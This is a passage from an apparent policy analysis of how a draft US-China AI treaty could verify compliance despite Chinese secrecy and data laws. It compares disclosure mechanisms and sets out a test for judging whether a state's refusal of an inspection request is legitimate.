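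The inspection article in Scher and colleagues' draft contains no such exclusion, but China and the United States could still block inspections of their own sites. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are those two countries. If either voted against it, the 24-hour deadline for opening the site would never start. The council also decides whether a party has broken the agreement, so an accused member could probably veto that finding as well. An agreement could remove the veto over inspections by letting them go ahead unless most members of a larger council objected. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this, requiring a three-quarters majority to stop an inspection.

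With a pre-cleared list, Chinese offices would decide once, in advance, that certain items are neither state secrets nor important data, and the laboratory could then report them within hours. The list could include the size of its model, its training computation, the number of chips in its own facilities and the basic facts of an incident. It could also include some monitoring data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a scheme in which auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late reply suggests that the chip is busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditors learn nothing about the content of the work.

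Anyone planning a breach can read a list of what developers may report and work around it. The list would also go out of date, since the review conferences in Scher and colleagues' draft come only every three years. Beijing could instead list what developers may not report and clear everything else about chips and training, as China's free-trade zones already do for data exports. New kinds of information would then be reportable by default, but so would any secret Beijing forgot to list.

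Some requests will fall outside any list, and a national authority could answer those by a deadline. The draft treaty requires a party that receives a concern to acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Under Chinese procedures, an official can take about four weeks to learn whether an unlisted item is secret, and a security assessment can last 57 working days. The authority could meet a five-day deadline only if it had the power to decide on behalf of the secrecy administration and the CAC.

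In five days, the leased hall could also perform 2.1 × 10^24 operations, twice the level at which the draft bans training, assuming, as before, that its chips run at half speed. The deadline would therefore need to be paired with a duty to preserve logs from the moment of the request.

The agreement must also settle whether silence counts as approval or as a refusal by the state. If it counted as approval, the engineer could go to prison for acting on it. Counting it as a refusal would protect him and put the question to the government. The draft has a stronger remedy for planned training runs. If a party does not give inspectors enough access to the code and data, the inspectorate can deny permission for the run, so the party that wants to train the model bears the consequences of secrecy. This remedy would not work for the leased hall if the agency never declared a run.

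A Chinese regulation that treated listed disclosures as approved would help the people involved most. The State Council could use it to supply the "relevant state provisions" that the State Secrets Law refers to. It could also give developers a legal duty to report, which could exempt the personal information in those reports from the usual data export procedures. The State Council can act quickly. Its April regulation had 20 articles and took effect on publication, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026).

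But a regulation ranks below a law and could not cancel the Criminal Law's penalties. Protecting the laboratory's engineers from them would require a decision by the Standing Committee, perhaps in the same vote that ratified the agreement. Beijing could also narrow the regulation overnight, so the agreement should require several months' notice of any change.

Reading rooms inside China suit material that Beijing will show but not release. The CAC does not consider reading data in China to be exporting it, so inspectors could see the laboratory's 30,000 logs there without a security assessment. At two minutes a log, eight inspectors working eight hours a day would need about 16 days, and they would want search software in the room. Scher and colleagues' draft has a similar arrangement for training code and data.

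The draft is less consistent about how information is shared afterward. Inspectors may pass on only what matters to the agreement, and no party gets access to another's models without the owner's consent. But the forwarding rule sends everything to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. A Chinese negotiator would insist that the text specify which rule prevails.

| Drafting choice | Speed | Protection of secrets | Chance of detecting a breach | Best use at the example laboratory |
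|---|---|---|---|---|
| General national-security exclusion | Immediate refusal | Very high | Very low for whatever it covers | The tenant's work in the leased hall, with a cap on chips |
| Pre-cleared list | Hours, once the list exists | High, if officials consider combined data | Moderate; poor for anything unlisted | Model size, training computation, chip counts, first incident warning |
| National authority with a deadline | Days | High | Moderate, if the laboratory must preserve its logs | Cyber test results and follow-up questions |
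| Chinese regulation approving listed disclosures | Hours, once in force | High, because Beijing writes it | The same as the list, with more candid staff | Engineers' answers on permitted subjects |
| Reading rooms inside China | Days to weeks | High; inspectors keep only notes | Good for logs and code, poor for weights | Incident logs and source code |

The list and the regulation work best together, because people will give cautious answers if they have a list but no protection from punishment. The general exclusion should come last and cover as little as possible, but it takes negotiators the least work, and both governments have reasons to prefer it.

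### Whether the laws are the real obstacle

Better clauses help only if Chinese law is what prevents disclosure. Some law firms that advise foreign companies think vague rules lead people to withhold information without being ordered to. The trade consultant Nigel Cory and others see the Communist Party's influence behind the regulators, which implies that regulators will approve disclosure once leaders want it.

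The CAC's published results support the lawyers, because it blocked more than a third of the important data items that companies asked to export. Most of those were probably ordinary commercial transfers that no senior leader had any reason to stop. The reviewers blocked them because their job was to decide whether each item needed to leave China.

The case of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, shows how a legal order can block cooperation with foreign investigators. In April 2024, EU officials investigating foreign subsidies inspected the company's premises in Poland and the Netherlands. They asked for access to employees' work email, including email not held on local servers, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026). On 15 May 2026 China's justice ministry declared the demand improper, in what China Justice Observer's *China Rejects EU Data Demands in First Case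 Countering Foreign Improper Jurisdiction* (2026) describes as the first use of the April regulation. The declaration barred all organisations and individuals from complying or helping, as Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into Chinese company constitutes unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) reported. A Nuctech manager who wanted to cooperate would have needed special permission.

But the Nuctech order was also a choice, because officials decided to make the designation and could have granted permission instead. The strongest evidence that political will matters comes from the audit inspections. Beijing let the Americans finish their work in Hong Kong months before it replaced the 2009 rules that required Chinese officials to lead such inspections. Cooperation has also failed without a legal barrier. Chinese officials withheld early COVID-19 records before either data law existed,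 and China stopped publishing its plutonium stocks without any change in the law.

The new incident channel was still not operational in mid-November 2026, according to sources cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), although naming a duty officer requires no legislation. The two sides had relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Washington is as responsible for the delay as Beijing. Bessent has said the talks aim to move "from opaque to more transparency", but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that they include no means of verification or enforcement. Neither government has yet asked the other for anything that Chinese secrecy law would clearly block.

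The decision to cooperate at all appears to be political, and the law matters most after that decision. China's leaders could open the example laboratory to inspectors if they wanted to, but an engineer answering questions without them present would still think about whether he could be prosecuted under the Criminal Law.

Clear exceptions would be useful even if a lack of political will turned out to be the main obstacle. If a regulation had approved the disclosure of chip counts and a laboratory still withheld them, nobody could plausibly blame the law.

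### A test for refusals

A refusal is easier to judge if both governments agree beforehand on what a proper one contains. Five questions would cover most cases.

- Does the reply cite a particular legal provision and connect it to the item requested?
- Does it name the body that could approve the disclosure and say whether that body has decided?
- Does it offer another way to resolve the concern?
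- Have similar sites given the same answer to the same request?
- Did the legal ground exist before the request and before any suspicion arose?

Whether the refusing state offers an alternative matters most, because an alternative is easy to offer if nothing is wrong. Managed access already works this way in chemical inspections. Timing is the easiest to check, since a Chinese classification should leave a dated record. The Nuctech order would do badly on timing, because the regulation behind it came two years after the EU's request. That doesn't prove bad faith, since the Data Security Law was in force in 2024 and might have justified the same refusal.

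In one hypothetical case, inspectors at the example laboratory ask in November for minute-by-minute power readings from the leased hall, and the national authority declines in writing three days later. In another, they ask in March for the job records of the laboratory's own 90,000 chips, five days after a former employee reported an undeclared training run. The laboratory answers that "relevant laws" prevent it from sharing them.

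| Question | Power readings from the leased hall | Job records from the laboratory's own chips |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | State Secrets Law, with the level and date of classification | "Relevant laws", then the Data Security Law, then state secrecy |
| Approving body | The secrecy administration, which confirmed the classification | None named |
| Alternative | A monthly yes or no from a sealed meter, and a look into two rooms chosen by the inspectors | None |
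| Other sites | Two other halls leased to government agencies gave the same answer | Two other developers supplied the same records |
| Timing | Classified 14 months before the request | First called secret 12 days after the request |
| Result | Sound | Suspect |

The laboratory's refusal to release the job records is suspect mainly because its explanation keeps changing and it had released the same kind of records for January and February. The inspectorate should ask for clarification, demand that the laboratory preserve the records, and offer to read them in China. If the authorities accept, the laboratory may have refused because a lawyer was afraid of breaking the law.

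Neither result would show what the chips had been doing. The agency in the leased hall could have classified its power readings 14 months earlier because it was already planning a secret training run. A state that intended to cheat would prepare its paperwork, offer a harmless alternative and have every site give the same reply.

A single refusal proves little, even if the test marks it as suspect. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 refusals hide a violation, and that the test marks six of those 10 as suspect, along with 18 of the 90 honest ones. Only six of the 24 suspect refusals, or a quarter, would hide a violation, compared with four of the 76 that passed, or about 5%. If cheats learned to pass more often, so that the test caught only three of the 10, one in seven suspect refusals would hide a violation, compared with about one in 11 of those that passed, and the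 test would barely separate the two groups. The test works better on a series of refusals, because an innocent explanation is less likely when a site repeatedly fails while its neighbours pass.

China's lists of secret matters also limit what can be checked. Inspectors can confirm that a refusal cites a provision and a date, but they cannot see whether the list it relies on covers the item. They could ask for a sealed copy of the relevant entry, to be opened if a dispute reached the council, and Beijing might agree if Washington did the same. The test has to apply to American refusals as well. If the Pentagon cited only national security for one of its data centres, its refusal would fail because it named no approving body and offered no alternative.

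A finding that a refusal is suspect should also have limited consequences. Scher and colleagues' draft allows a party with "credible evidence" of a serious violation to take protective action, including sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. If a government treated such a refusal as credible evidence, a badly written letter from a laboratory's lawyer could start a conflict. An agreement could prevent that by stating that a refusal alone justifies further questions and inspections, but never the use of force.
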